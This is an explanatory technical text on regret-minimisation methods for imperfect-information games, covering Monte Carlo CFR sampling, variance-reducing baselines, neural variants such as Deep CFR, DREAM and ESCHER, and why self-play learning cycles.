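Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, |*I*ᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets, and |*A*| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The guaranteed error is proportional to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. The limit is usually very loose. For the penny game, it allows a NashConv of 2.14 after seven iterations, almost seven times the true figure.

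### Looking at part of the tree

Going through the whole tree quickly becomes impractical. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands to reduce this to 1.65 × 10¹² states. On each iteration, they drew one set of cards at random and updated only the 18,496 states consistent with it. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its strategy was exploitable for less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After two billion iterations, this fell to 2.2 thousandths, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. These figures cover only opponents who group hands in the same way. An opponent who distinguished between hands that the program had grouped together could win more.

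Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, extended the idea to any game and any way of sampling. In Monte Carlo CFR, each iteration draws a subset of the game's possible endings and ignores the rest. Let *q*(*z*) be the probability that an iteration includes the ending *z*. The sampled counterfactual value of an information set *I* is:

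sampled *v*_cf(*I*) = sum over sampled *z* passing through *I* of [1 / *q*(*z*)] × *P*₋ᵢ(*h*) × *P*(*h* → *z*) × *u*ᵢ(*z*)

In this formula, *h* is the history in *I* that leads to *z*, *P*(*h* → *z*) is the probability of going from *h* to *z* under the current strategies, and *u*ᵢ(*z*) is the player's payoff. Without the factor 1/*q*(*z*), these are the terms of the exact counterfactual value. An ending with *q*(*z*) = 1/50 appears on average in one iteration out of fifty and counts fifty times as much when it does, so its average contribution equals its term in the exact value. The estimate is therefore unbiased under any sampling method that gives every relevant ending some chance of appearing.

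Lanctot and colleagues described two sampling schemes that are still standard. Outcome sampling plays a single game from start to finish and updates only the information sets that game reaches. External sampling draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random but tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating.

Suppose both players in Kuhn poker follow an equilibrium, and the first player has passed with the Queen and faces a bet. Calling has a counterfactual value of −2/9. Suppose also that outcome sampling chooses the first player's actions 50:50 at each decision and leaves the deal and the second player's actions at their true probabilities. A sampled game has the first player calling a bluffing Jack with probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/72, and the sampled value of calling is 72 × 1/18 × 2 = 8. It has the first player calling a King with probability 3/72, which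 gives −8. The estimate is zero with probability 17/18. The average is the correct −2/9, but the standard deviation is 1.87, more than eight times the size of the value.

External sampling examines both calling and folding whenever the cards and the bet lead to this decision. Here *q*(*z*) equals the other player's and the deal's contribution to the probability of reaching *z*, so it cancels out of the formula. The estimate for calling is 2 with probability 1/18, −2 with probability 3/18, and zero otherwise. The average is the same, and the standard deviation falls to 0.92.

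### Cost per iteration and access to the game

External sampling is less noisy than outcome sampling but visits more of the tree on each iteration. When the players make about equally many decisions, it visits roughly the square root of the number of histories, while outcome sampling visits a single path. Lanctot and colleagues timed the methods on four games: one-card poker (Kuhn poker with a larger pack), the bidding game Goofspiel, a form of tic-tac-toe in which moves are revealed after a delay, and Princess and Monster, a chase in which neither player sees the other.

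| Game | Histories (millions) | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 22.4 | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70.4 | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

In Goofspiel, more than 700,000 iterations of outcome sampling can run in the time of one iteration of full CFR. Outcome sampling and external sampling both brought NashConv (which Lanctot and colleagues call exploitability) below 0.5 in that game after visiting a few million nodes, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full CFR in all four games, although only narrowly in latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but worse than full CFR in latent tic-tac-toe. The researchers could not say which properties of a game favour one sampling scheme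 over the other.

External sampling requires a simulator because it has to return to the same position and try another action. Outcome sampling can learn from games as they happen. If the opponent's actions come from the opponent's real strategy, the opponent's probabilities cancel out of the formula and the learner doesn't need to know them. For this reason, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), which combines CFR with neural networks, uses outcome sampling. The player being updated sometimes chooses a random action and otherwise follows the current strategy, while the opponent always follows the current strategy.

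### How fast the noise grows

Suppose an action is worth 1 and the program samples it with probability 0.1. The estimate is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. It averages 1, and its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9.

Suppose that reaching the payoff takes *k* such actions in a row. The strategy under evaluation would take each one with certainty, but the program samples each with probability 0.1. The whole path appears with probability 1/10ᵏ and gives an estimate of 10ᵏ when it does, so the variance is 10ᵏ − 1, or 99 for two steps and 99,999 for five. Estimating the value with a standard error of 0.1 would take 900 samples for one step and about ten million for five.

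If the program sampled according to its current strategy, it would take the path every time, which would remove this problem, but it would also stop checking actions that it currently avoids. Lanctot and colleagues got good results in all four games by choosing a random action 60% of the time. By their theory, sampling should make the rarest ending as likely as possible, which would require more exploration than that, but they concluded that some bias toward likely outcomes helps in practice.

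### Baselines

A baseline is a guess at an action's value that reduces the noise of a sampled estimate without biasing it. The program starts from the guess and uses the sample only to correct it. If the guess is *b* and the program samples the action with probability *q*, the estimate is *b* when it doesn't sample the action, and *b* + (*sampled value* − *b*) / *q* when it does.

With a baseline of 0.9 in the one-step example, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.9 a tenth of the time and 0.9 otherwise. The average is still 1, but the variance falls from 9 to 0.09. With a perfect baseline of 1, the estimate is always 1, so the variance is zero. A bad baseline also leaves the average correct, but it can make the variance larger than it would be with no baseline.

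Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, applied baselines to Monte Carlo CFR and called the result VR-MCCFR. After sampling a game, the program works backwards from the final payoff. At each history *h*, the estimates are:

for the sampled action: *û*(*h*, *a*) = *b*(*I*, *a*) + [*û*(*ha*) − *b*(*I*, *a*)] / *q*(*h*, *a*)

for every other action: *û*(*h*, *a*) = *b*(*I*, *a*)

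for the history itself: *û*(*h*) = sum over *a* of σ(*h*, *a*) × *û*(*h*, *a*)

Here *ha* is the history after action *a*, *q*(*h*, *a*) is the probability of sampling that action at *h*, and σ(*h*, *a*) is its probability under the current strategy. The same calculation at the preceding history then uses the estimate *û*(*h*), so each estimate benefits from the corrections made further down the path. The baseline is a running average of earlier estimates at the same information set, with more weight on recent ones.

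The table below extends the numerical example to several steps and compares a baseline used only at the first step with baselines used at every step.

| Steps | Variance with no baseline | 0.9 at the first step only | 0.9 at every step | Perfect baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 99 | 90.09 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 999 | 990.09 | 9.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 99,999 | 99,990.09 | 999.99 | 0 |

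A single baseline hardly helps on a long path, because most of the noise comes from the later steps. Baselines at every step cut the variance by a factor of 100 for paths of any length, but the variance still grows tenfold with each additional step unless the baselines are perfect. Schmid and colleagues found the same dependence in Leduc poker, where most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the recursion or used one baseline per information set instead of one per action.

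In Leduc, the complete method reduced the measured variance by a factor of about 1,000 and reached a given exploitability about ten times faster than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR. It also made sampling work with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero after each iteration and gives later strategies more weight in the average. Without baselines, sampled CFR+ did worse than sampled CFR in long runs, possibly because resetting a noisy total to zero discards unlucky samples and keeps lucky ones. Sampled CFR+ with baselines needed 250 times fewer iterations than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR. After a million iterations, the learned baselines performed nearly as well as the true values would have.

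These large gains depended on Schmid and colleagues' sampling method, which sampled the betting but updated every private hand consistent with it, instead of following one deal. Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, tested the same baseline with plain outcome sampling in Leduc and found only a modest improvement. They did better by keeping a separate baseline for each history instead of one for each information set. Although players can't see each other's cards during a game, all the cards are available during self-play training, so the baseline doesn't have to average over strong and weak opposing hands.

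Davis and colleagues also showed why zero, which is the same as using no baseline, can be a poor guess. They changed Leduc so that player 2 always pays player 1 an extra 100 chips after each game. The payment doesn't change correct play, but every estimate without a baseline now includes about 100 chips multiplied by a large weight. In the one-step example above, raising the value from 1 to 101 would increase the variance from 9 to almost 92,000. In the altered game, every baseline they tried had a large advantage over using none.

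Their best method, the predictive baseline, calculates the next strategy's value along the path just sampled and stores it as the next baseline. If the sampling covers all private hands, the baselines become exact once the program has sampled every ending at least once. They stay exact because the program then changes its strategy only at histories whose baselines it updates at the same time. In the Leduc experiments, the measured variance fell to zero. Convergence can still be slower than with full CFR, because each iteration updates only part of the tree, and the choice of part still adds noise.

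All these baselines need memory proportional to the size of the game tree, which is one reason to replace them with neural networks in larger games. Researchers also use baselines to reduce the effect of luck on match results.

### What the guarantees require

The guarantee for Monte Carlo CFR covers two-player zero-sum games in which players never forget what they knew or did. It applies to the average strategy and holds with high probability, since an unlucky run of samples is always possible. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that it otherwise rests on two conditions for the estimates:

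- Each estimate must be unbiased, given everything that has happened in training so far.
- There must be a fixed limit on how large an estimate can get. For outcome sampling, this means that no ending the opponent and the deal could produce may have a sampling probability too close to zero.

Farina and colleagues proved that any regret-minimising method can use sampled values that meet these conditions, and they also tightened the guarantee. In the original analysis by Lanctot and colleagues, the bound on regret grows with 1/√*p*, where *p* is the accepted probability of failure. In the newer analysis, sampling adds a term that grows only with the square root of log(1/*p*). For a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the two factors are 100 and about 3. After a million iterations with external sampling, the added term raises NashConv by at most about 1.1% of the payoff range, with 95% probability,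 on top of the regret the method would have if the sampled values were the true ones.

Outcome sampling has a much weaker guarantee because its estimates can be very large. Farina and colleagues designed a "balanced" sampling strategy that makes a player's least likely action sequence as likely as possible. Even with this strategy, in an enlarged Leduc game with 6,007 action sequences per player, the noise term in the guarantee is about 6,000 times as large as with external sampling. Offsetting that would take 36 million times as many iterations. Outcome sampling does far better than this in practice, as the Goofspiel result above shows, so the worst-case limits are a poor guide to which scheme will be faster in a given game. However, these limits help explain why researchers often choose external sampling when a simulator is available. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), an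 early neural version of CFR, takes its convergence analysis from external sampling.

The guarantees also assume that the program stores a separate regret for every action at every information set. A neural network that approximates the regrets adds errors that more sampling alone doesn't remove.

### Dealing the cards more evenly

Baselines reduce noise by improving what a program does with each sample. A program can also reduce noise by choosing its samples more evenly. If it deals cards independently on every iteration, some deals will come up too often and others too rarely for long stretches. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) replaces the independent draws with a sequence that spreads them out.

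At each point in the tree where the game deals a card, the program picks a random starting number between 0 and 1. On every later visit, it adds 0.618, the fractional part of the golden ratio, to the previous number and drops the whole-number part. The result determines the card. With three equally likely cards, numbers below 1/3 might mean the Jack, those from 1/3 to 2/3 the Queen, and the rest the King. Starting from 0.1, the sequence runs 0.100, 0.718, 0.336, 0.954, 0.572, 0.190, which gives Jack, King, Queen, King, Queen, Jack. Each card comes up exactly twice in these six deals, which would happen 12% of the time with independent draws.

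With external sampling and the same amount of computation, this change lowered final exploitability by 28% in Kuhn poker and 25% in Leduc. In Leduc-style games with packs of six, ten and twelve cards, the reductions ranged from 19% to 34%. The gain persisted in Leduc when the researchers added a form of baseline, but it is small compared with what baselines achieved in that game. If exploitability falls with the square root of the number of iterations, a 25% reduction is equivalent to running about 1.8 times as many iterations, compared with 250 times for VR-MCCFR combined with CFR+.

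The method did little outside small poker games. It lowered exploitability by 4% in a small version of Goofspiel, but had no detectable effect in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, or in four endgames from no-limit Texas hold'em. In the endgames, the program typically visited each dealing point only three to ten times, compared with tens or hundreds of times in Kuhn and Leduc. A sequence that evens out over many visits is unlikely to help with so few. Full-sized games have far more dealing points, so the problem would probably be worse there.

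The even spacing also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Each card, taken alone, has the correct probability, and Li and colleagues proved that the estimates are unbiased if the strategies are fixed in advance. In training, however, the current strategy depends on earlier cards from the same sequence, so the next card may be correlated with the strategy it helps evaluate. They bounded the resulting bias at a single dealing point but did not prove that the whole method converges. Restarting the sequence with a new random number on each pass through the tree restores the standard guarantee, but the improvement almost vanished when they tested a similar version that restarted on each iteration.

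## What changes when neural networks estimate the values?

The methods described so far keep a table with a regret for every action at every information set. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁴ information sets, and training improves the table only at the ones it visits. Poker programs long grouped similar hands to keep the table small, but designing the groups takes expert knowledge. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* points out that a good grouping also depends on the equilibrium being computed.

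A neural network can replace the table. In poker, it takes in the cards a player can see and the betting so far, and outputs an estimated value for each action. It can estimate values at information sets absent from its training data by generalizing from similar ones. Deep CFR was the first neural version of CFR to succeed in large games. It used a network with 98,948 parameters for flop hold'em, a two-round version of limit hold'em with more than a billion information sets.

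Networks make errors, and in self-play the correct values also keep changing. In the first four iterations of the penny game in the previous section, player 2's average loss from choosing Tails was 1, 2, 0.5 and 0, because player 1's strategy kept changing. A network that learned this loss on the second iteration would be wrong by 1.5 on the third. Regrets averaged over all of training change more slowly. Player 2's average regret for Tails was 0.17 after both the sixth and seventh iterations, although player 2's strategy changed sharply between them. A program that learns average regrets can therefore keep its old data, while one that learns current values has to keep correcting its estimates.

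### Deep CFR

Deep CFR updates one player at a time, in four steps:

1. It runs a fixed number of external-sampling passes, typically 10,000, which try every action of the player being updated.
2. At each of that player's information sets, it records every action's advantage in a memory. The advantage is how much more the action earned than the current strategy.
3. It trains a new network from scratch to predict the recorded advantages, giving later iterations more weight.
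4. It applies regret matching to the predictions to get the player's next strategy.

The memory holds 40 million information sets per player. Once it is full, the program uses reservoir sampling, which replaces old records at random so that every record made so far is equally likely to remain.

Regrets weight each iteration by the probability that the opponent and the deal lead to the information set. The recorded advantages leave this weight out, but sampling restores it by recording likelier positions more often. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker has passed with the Queen and faces a bet. On one iteration, the second player bets every King and no Jacks, so calling earns 1 less than folding, and the position comes up in 1/6 of passes. On the next, the second player also bets every Jack, so calling earns 1 more than folding, and the position comes up in 1/3 of passes. The regrets favour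 calling by −1/6 + 1/3 = 1/6. The memory holds twice as many records from the second iteration, so their average favours calling by (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. The two results differ only by a positive factor shared by every action, so regret matching produces the same strategy from either.

CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy, so Deep CFR stores each iteration's action probabilities in another memory and trains a separate network on them at the end. A variant called Single Deep CFR avoids this second network's errors. It saves the advantage network from every iteration, picks one at random before each game, and uses it for the whole game, as *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) describes. Keeping the same network throughout gives each iteration's strategy the right weight in the average.

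In 2018, Deep CFR reached a NashConv of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game in flop hold'em, compared with 47 for the previous leading neural method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). In NFSP, each player learns a best response to the opponent's average past play. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as a table-based solution that divided the game into 3.6 million groups of situations. In full limit hold'em, where the researchers measured only match results, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game and lost by 11 to a table-based program with 330 million groups.

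In flop hold'em, continuing to train one network instead of training a new one on each iteration raised the final exploitability by about 50%. When no action had a positive predicted advantage, playing all actions with equal probability, as standard regret matching does, also raised it by about 50% compared with choosing the action with the highest prediction. When the memory kept only the most recent records, exploitability stopped falling once the memory was full.

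Double Neural CFR, developed at the same time, combined CFR and neural networks differently. It used "robust sampling", in which the player being updated explores actions uniformly at random. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* questions whether the method is theoretically sound and notes that its tests covered only small games. Both methods need a simulator.

### DREAM

Steinberger and colleagues designed DREAM to learn from complete games, without a simulator. It combines outcome sampling with the baselines described in the previous section, but the baselines come from a network instead of a table. For each action, the network learns to predict any immediate payoff plus its own estimate of the next position's value under the current strategies. DREAM has no baselines for the cards, because using them requires knowing the probability of each deal.

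A baseline makes the correction to each estimate smaller, but DREAM still divides that correction by the sampling probability. It also gives extra weight to data from information sets that its sampling rarely reaches. Steinberger and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − *p*, a player's average regret is at most:

(Δ / √*T*) × [ |*I*ᵢ| √|*A*| + 2 (|*A*| / ε)ᵈ √(2 log(1/*p*)) ]

Here ε is the rate of random exploration, and *d* is the largest number of decisions the player can face in one game. The other symbols mean the same as in the limit for CFR in the previous section. With three actions and 60% exploration, (|*A*| / ε)ᵈ is 625 for four decisions and almost ten million for ten. The bound doesn't account for network errors or the quality of the baselines, so it describes a worst case.

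In Leduc, DREAM performed as well as Single Deep CFR, which used a simulator, and needed about a hundredth as many samples as NFSP. Single Deep CFR with outcome sampling and no baselines did badly. In flop hold'em, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning opponent against each finished strategy, and DREAM lost far less to its opponent than NFSP did. These losses are lower bounds on exploitability, because a better opponent could have won more.

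### Critics that see the hidden cards

DREAM's baseline network receives both players' cards. A network that estimates the values of actions during training is often called a critic, and it can use hidden information because it doesn't choose actions during a real game. The network that chooses actions can use only the information available to its player.

In the Kuhn poker example, the first player has passed with the Queen and faces a bet. A critic that sees the opponent's card assigns calling a value of 2 against a Jack and −2 against a King. The strategy network receives the same input in both cases, so it can learn only the average, which is −1 at equilibrium. If the strategy network also saw the card, it would learn to call against a Jack and fold against a King, which would be useless in a real game, where the card is hidden. This would be the strategy fusion described earlier.

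The average is correct only if the hidden cards appear as often as they would under the strategy being evaluated. Training methods therefore have the opponent follow that strategy and add random exploration only to the moves of the player being updated. In self-play, the program can see both hands because it controls both players, but records of real poker games often lack the hidden cards because players who fold usually don't show their hands.

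*The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) gave the critic a larger role. Its method, ARMAC, saves networks from earlier iterations instead of the records of advantages that Deep CFR saves. To produce training data, ARMAC picks an earlier iteration at random and has the opponent play its strategy from that iteration. The critic saved from the same iteration estimates how much each action would have gained or lost. A second network, which sees only the player's own information, learns the average of these estimates. Because the average covers all the earlier iterations, it is proportional to the cumulative regret that CFR would have calculated.

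The critic estimates the value of every action, including actions the program didn't try, so ARMAC does not need to divide by sampling probabilities. The disadvantage is that any systematic error in the critic biases the regrets, whereas a poor baseline in DREAM makes the estimates noisier but leaves their average correct.

In its best runs, ARMAC reached a NashConv of 0.18 in Leduc, where random play scores 4.74. It reached 0.095 in Liar's Dice and 0.5 in a five-card version of Goofspiel. NFSP did worse than ARMAC in Liar's Dice but better in Goofspiel. An outcome-sampling version of neural CFR with learned baselines did much worse than ARMAC in all three games. That comparison is weak evidence about DREAM because, as Gruslys and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments in *DREAM* used a far larger network, poker-specific inputs and more than ten times as much training per iteration.

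### ESCHER

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, also use a critic's values directly, but evaluate the current strategies instead of replaying old ones. ESCHER trains a network to estimate *q*(*h*, *a*), the value of action *a* at the full history *h*, including the hidden cards. The history's own value, *v*(*h*), is the average of these numbers under the current strategy. Whenever a sampled game passes through *h*, the regret estimate for each action is:

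*q*(*h*, *a*) − *v*(*h*)

During sampling, ESCHER chooses the updated player's actions from a fixed strategy rather than the current one. In the experiments, this fixed strategy gave every action the same probability. Let *w*(*I*) be the probability that actions chosen this way lead to the information set *I*. If the value network is exact, the estimates average *w*(*I*) times the true counterfactual regret. Since *w*(*I*) is the same for every action and on every iteration, it cancels in regret matching. If the sampling strategy changed during training, the estimates would give some iterations more weight than others.

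In the earlier Kuhn example, outcome sampling estimated the counterfactual value of calling with the Queen as 8, −8 or 0. With the same 50:50 sampling, ESCHER's estimate would be 2 with probability 1/36, −2 with probability 3/36, and 0 otherwise. The average is −1/9, half the true −2/9, because the sampler passes with the Queen only half the time. The standard deviation is 0.66, or 1.31 after doubling the estimates to put them on the same scale as those of the other methods. The standard deviation is 1.87 for outcome sampling and 0.92 for external sampling.

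The difference grows in longer games. McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of regret estimates over the first five iterations in hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex. They also tested two intermediate methods, each adding one feature of DREAM to ESCHER.

| Game | ESCHER | With baseline corrections | With importance weights for reaching the position | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
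| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 board | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5×5 board | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Part of the gap between ESCHER and DREAM comes from scale, because ESCHER's estimates average only *w*(*I*) times the true regret, and *w*(*I*) can be tiny. Comparing ESCHER with the second column removes this difference, because both leave out the same weights. Baseline corrections alone raised the variance by a factor of about 160 to 2,500. They divide the value network's errors by a sampling probability at each step, and these divisions multiply along the path.

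ESCHER's fixed sampling has its own drawback in long games. If every decision offers three options, the sampler makes any particular sequence of ten choices only once in 59,049 games on average. In McAleer and colleagues' bound, the limit on regret is inversely proportional to the smallest *w*(*I*), so a single rarely visited position can raise the limit for the whole game by this factor. DREAM's bound would contain the same factor, 3¹⁰, if its exploration were completely random. In theory, then, ESCHER has the same difficulty with long games. Its practical advantage is that its estimates are easier for a network to learn, because they stay within the range of the game's payoffs if the value network's outputs do.

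Choosing actions at random can also mean that most of the training covers positions that sensible players avoid. If each move offers one good option and nine blunders, a random sampler makes four good moves in a row once in 10,000 games. According to the theory, the best sampling strategy would reach every ending equally often. McAleer and colleagues approximated this by giving each action equal probability, and left better sampling strategies to future work.

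ESCHER performed about as well as DREAM and NFSP in phantom tic-tac-toe, beat both in the larger Dark Hex game, and won over 90% of its matches against each of them in dark chess. The researchers relied on match results because these games were too large for them to calculate exploitability. In dark chess, DREAM and NFSP played no better than random, so beating them was weak evidence of skill. All three programs chose moves from the current observation alone, and the researchers did not expect any of them to play strongly. In small games, where the researchers could measure exploitability, they tested table-based versions and gave both ESCHER and DREAM exact values. ESCHER was merely competitive in those games, despite its much lower variance.

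### Discounted versions

Researchers have found faster variants of tabular CFR. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives less weight to regrets from early iterations, when the strategies are poor. One of its variants beat CFR+, the previous leader, in every game they tested. Deep CFR can imitate the simplest variant by giving later records in its memory more weight, but that memory doesn't work for methods that reset negative regret totals to zero.

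Suppose an action's regret is −3 on one iteration and 2 on the next. Resetting negative totals to zero after each iteration gives totals of 0 and then 2. In the opposite order, the same regrets give totals of 2 and then 0. The average regret is −1/2 in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the final total should be 2 or 0.

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) solves this by training each network on the output of the previous one. On iteration *t*, the target for each action is:

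max(*previous prediction*, 0) × (*t* − 1)ᵅ / ((*t* − 1)ᵅ + 1) + *new advantage*

With α = 2, the program halves the previous total on the second iteration and multiplies it by 4/5 on the third. The discount soon becomes negligible after that. The program estimates advantages by outcome sampling with a learned baseline, as in DREAM. It clears its memory of advantages after every iteration and needs fewer training steps than if it started each network from scratch. A second, "predictive" version also assumes that the next iteration's advantages will resemble the latest ones, and adds these predicted advantages to the total before choosing a strategy.

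A network that builds on the previous one can inherit its mistakes, and there is no new data to correct them at information sets that did not come up in the latest games. The totals also give each iteration's advantage the same weight, however often the opponent's strategy led to the position. In the Kuhn example above, where calling was 1 worse than folding on one iteration and 1 better on the next, the plain sum is zero, although the true regrets favour calling. The researchers describe their method as a weighted form of CFR.

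Over four runs in each of eight games, both versions reduced exploitability faster than DREAM and outcome-sampling Deep CFR in most games. The researchers also trained the methods on flop hold'em and tested them against five rule-based programs. The new versions won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per game on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and outcome-sampling Deep CFR lost 7.8. The predictions made no clear difference in these matches. Wins against five fixed opponents are weak evidence of how a strategy would do against a worst-case opponent. The experiments did not include ESCHER, which the researchers considered slow to train because it needs accurate values.

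### How prediction errors become exploitable

With exact regrets, running CFR for longer brings exploitability as close to zero as desired. Network errors put a floor under the guarantee. For Deep CFR, the researchers proved that as the number of iterations grows, each player's average regret is, with high probability, at most:

4 |*I*ᵢ| √(|*A*| Δ ε_L)

In this formula, ε_L is a limit on how far the network's mean squared error on its memory exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve. Even a perfect predictor would have some error, because the sampled advantages are noisy. The corresponding limit on NashConv is twice the formula's value if the players have the same number of information sets. The proof assumes that the memory never fills up, and it does not cover errors in the separate average-strategy network.

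The limit is far too loose to certify a strategy. Leduc has 468 information sets per player and at most three actions at each. If the payoffs are scaled to a range of 1 and ε_L is one millionth, the formula limits average regret only to 3.2, more than three times the largest possible loss. However, the experiments in flop hold'em showed a similar floor. Fewer training steps per iteration raised Deep CFR's final exploitability, whereas fewer passes through the game only slowed its convergence.

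McAleer and colleagues derived an error term for ESCHER that is proportional to the value network's largest error. Their formula adds this term to the total regret only once, but an error that persists throughout training would contribute on every iteration. It is therefore safer to treat the term as a floor on the average regret.

The limits are loose partly because an average error doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a network's mean squared error is 0.0001. It could be wrong by 0.01 everywhere, or wrong by a whole unit at a position that makes up one in 10,000 of its records and exact everywhere else. If the second error makes the player lose one unit whenever the position arises, the loss in training is only 0.0001 per game. An opponent who can force the position every time will win an extra unit per game.

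Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which the first player never opens with a bet. If both players train near this equilibrium, the second player gets almost no data on how to play the Queen against an opening bet. A network that wrongly folds there would rarely lose chips for this mistake in training, but a first player could exploit it by betting every Jack, just as with the cautious player in the first section.

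Self-play can repair this kind of fault. When Deep CFR updates the first player, it evaluates betting the Jack. The bet gains money against the Queen, so the first player begins to bet the Jack more often, and the second player gets the missing data. In a large game, reaching the weak position may take several moves that look unprofitable until the last one. The training opponent will make those moves only if its network predicts the gain correctly. If it doesn't, the fault can survive training, and an opponent built to look for it can exploit it.

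Regret matching can also turn a small error into a large change in strategy. At equilibrium, all the actions that a player mixes between have the same expected value, so their average regrets approach zero as training continues. The differences between these regrets shrink too, but the network's errors may not. For example, if the true average regrets are 0.002 for calling and 0.001 for folding, the player should call two-thirds of the time, but predictions of 0.003 and 0 would make the player call every time.

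ARMAC's results in no-limit hold'em show that one test can miss a weakness that another exposes. Gruslys and colleagues limited the game to four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. They tested the trained strategy against local best response, a program that searches a few moves ahead for ways to exploit an opponent. ARMAC won 519 chips per hand when the program could use all four actions, but even after 18 days of training it lost 46 chips per hand when the program could only fold or call.

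## Why does self-play training go in circles, and what stops it?

The guarantee for CFR and its neural versions applies to the average of all the strategies that training produces. In the simplest form of self-play, a learner repeatedly plays against a copy of itself and shifts its strategy toward the actions that would have earned more. Its designers keep the latest strategy, not the average. Rudolph and colleagues warn that in games with hidden information, this can produce a strategy that is as exploitable as possible.

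Rock-paper-scissors shows why self-play training can go in circles. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. The winner scores 1 and the loser scores −1. Each player chooses without knowing the other's move, and in the only equilibrium, both play each action with probability 1/3. A learner that always plays Rock would do better against a copy of itself by switching to Paper. Once the copy also plays Paper, Scissors does better, and after that Rock does. Each switch improves the learner's score against its latest opponent, but after three switches it is playing Rock again.

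### Learning in small steps

Most learning methods change a strategy gradually. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η*q*) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here *q* is what the action earns against the current opponent, and η is the step size.

Suppose the learner plays Rock 60% of the time and Paper and Scissors 20% each. Against this strategy, Rock earns 0, Paper earns 0.40 and Scissors earns −0.40, so the strategy is exploitable for 0.40 per game. With η = 1, one update changes the probabilities to 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13. The learner plays Paper more often, as it should, but plays Scissors, the only action that beats Paper, less often. An opponent who always plays Paper therefore wins 0.45 per game, up from 0.40.

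| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The strategy moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, and each action's share swings further than before.

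Smaller steps make the spiral tighter, but they don't bring the learner to the equilibrium. If the steps were infinitely small, the product of the three probabilities would never change. The logarithm of each probability grows at a rate equal to the action's earnings minus the learner's average earnings. Against a copy of itself, the learner's average is zero and the three actions' earnings add up to zero, so the sum of the logarithms stays constant. The product starts at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024 and stays there, but at the equilibrium it is 1/27, or about 0.037, so the learner circles the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

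With any larger step size, the rescaling divides all three probabilities by a number greater than 1 unless the learner is already at the equilibrium, so their product shrinks with every update. In the table, the product falls to 0.022 after one update and 0.002 after thirteen, which means at least one action has become very rare.

### Recurrence and chaos

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that this circling is typical of "follow the regularised leader" methods in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action some probability. These methods choose the strategy with the highest total past payoff after subtracting a penalty for being too lopsided. They include multiplicative weights and a form of gradient ascent. With infinitely small steps, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily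 close to that point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

The proof combines two facts. A conserved quantity like the product above keeps the learners from drifting away, and learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. The learners' average regret still falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time, so low regret is not evidence that play has settled down. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, these methods can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomisation.

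Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the result to games with several moves and hidden information. The extension still requires an interior equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability, and many such games lack one. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player should never call with the Jack, so no equilibrium is interior.

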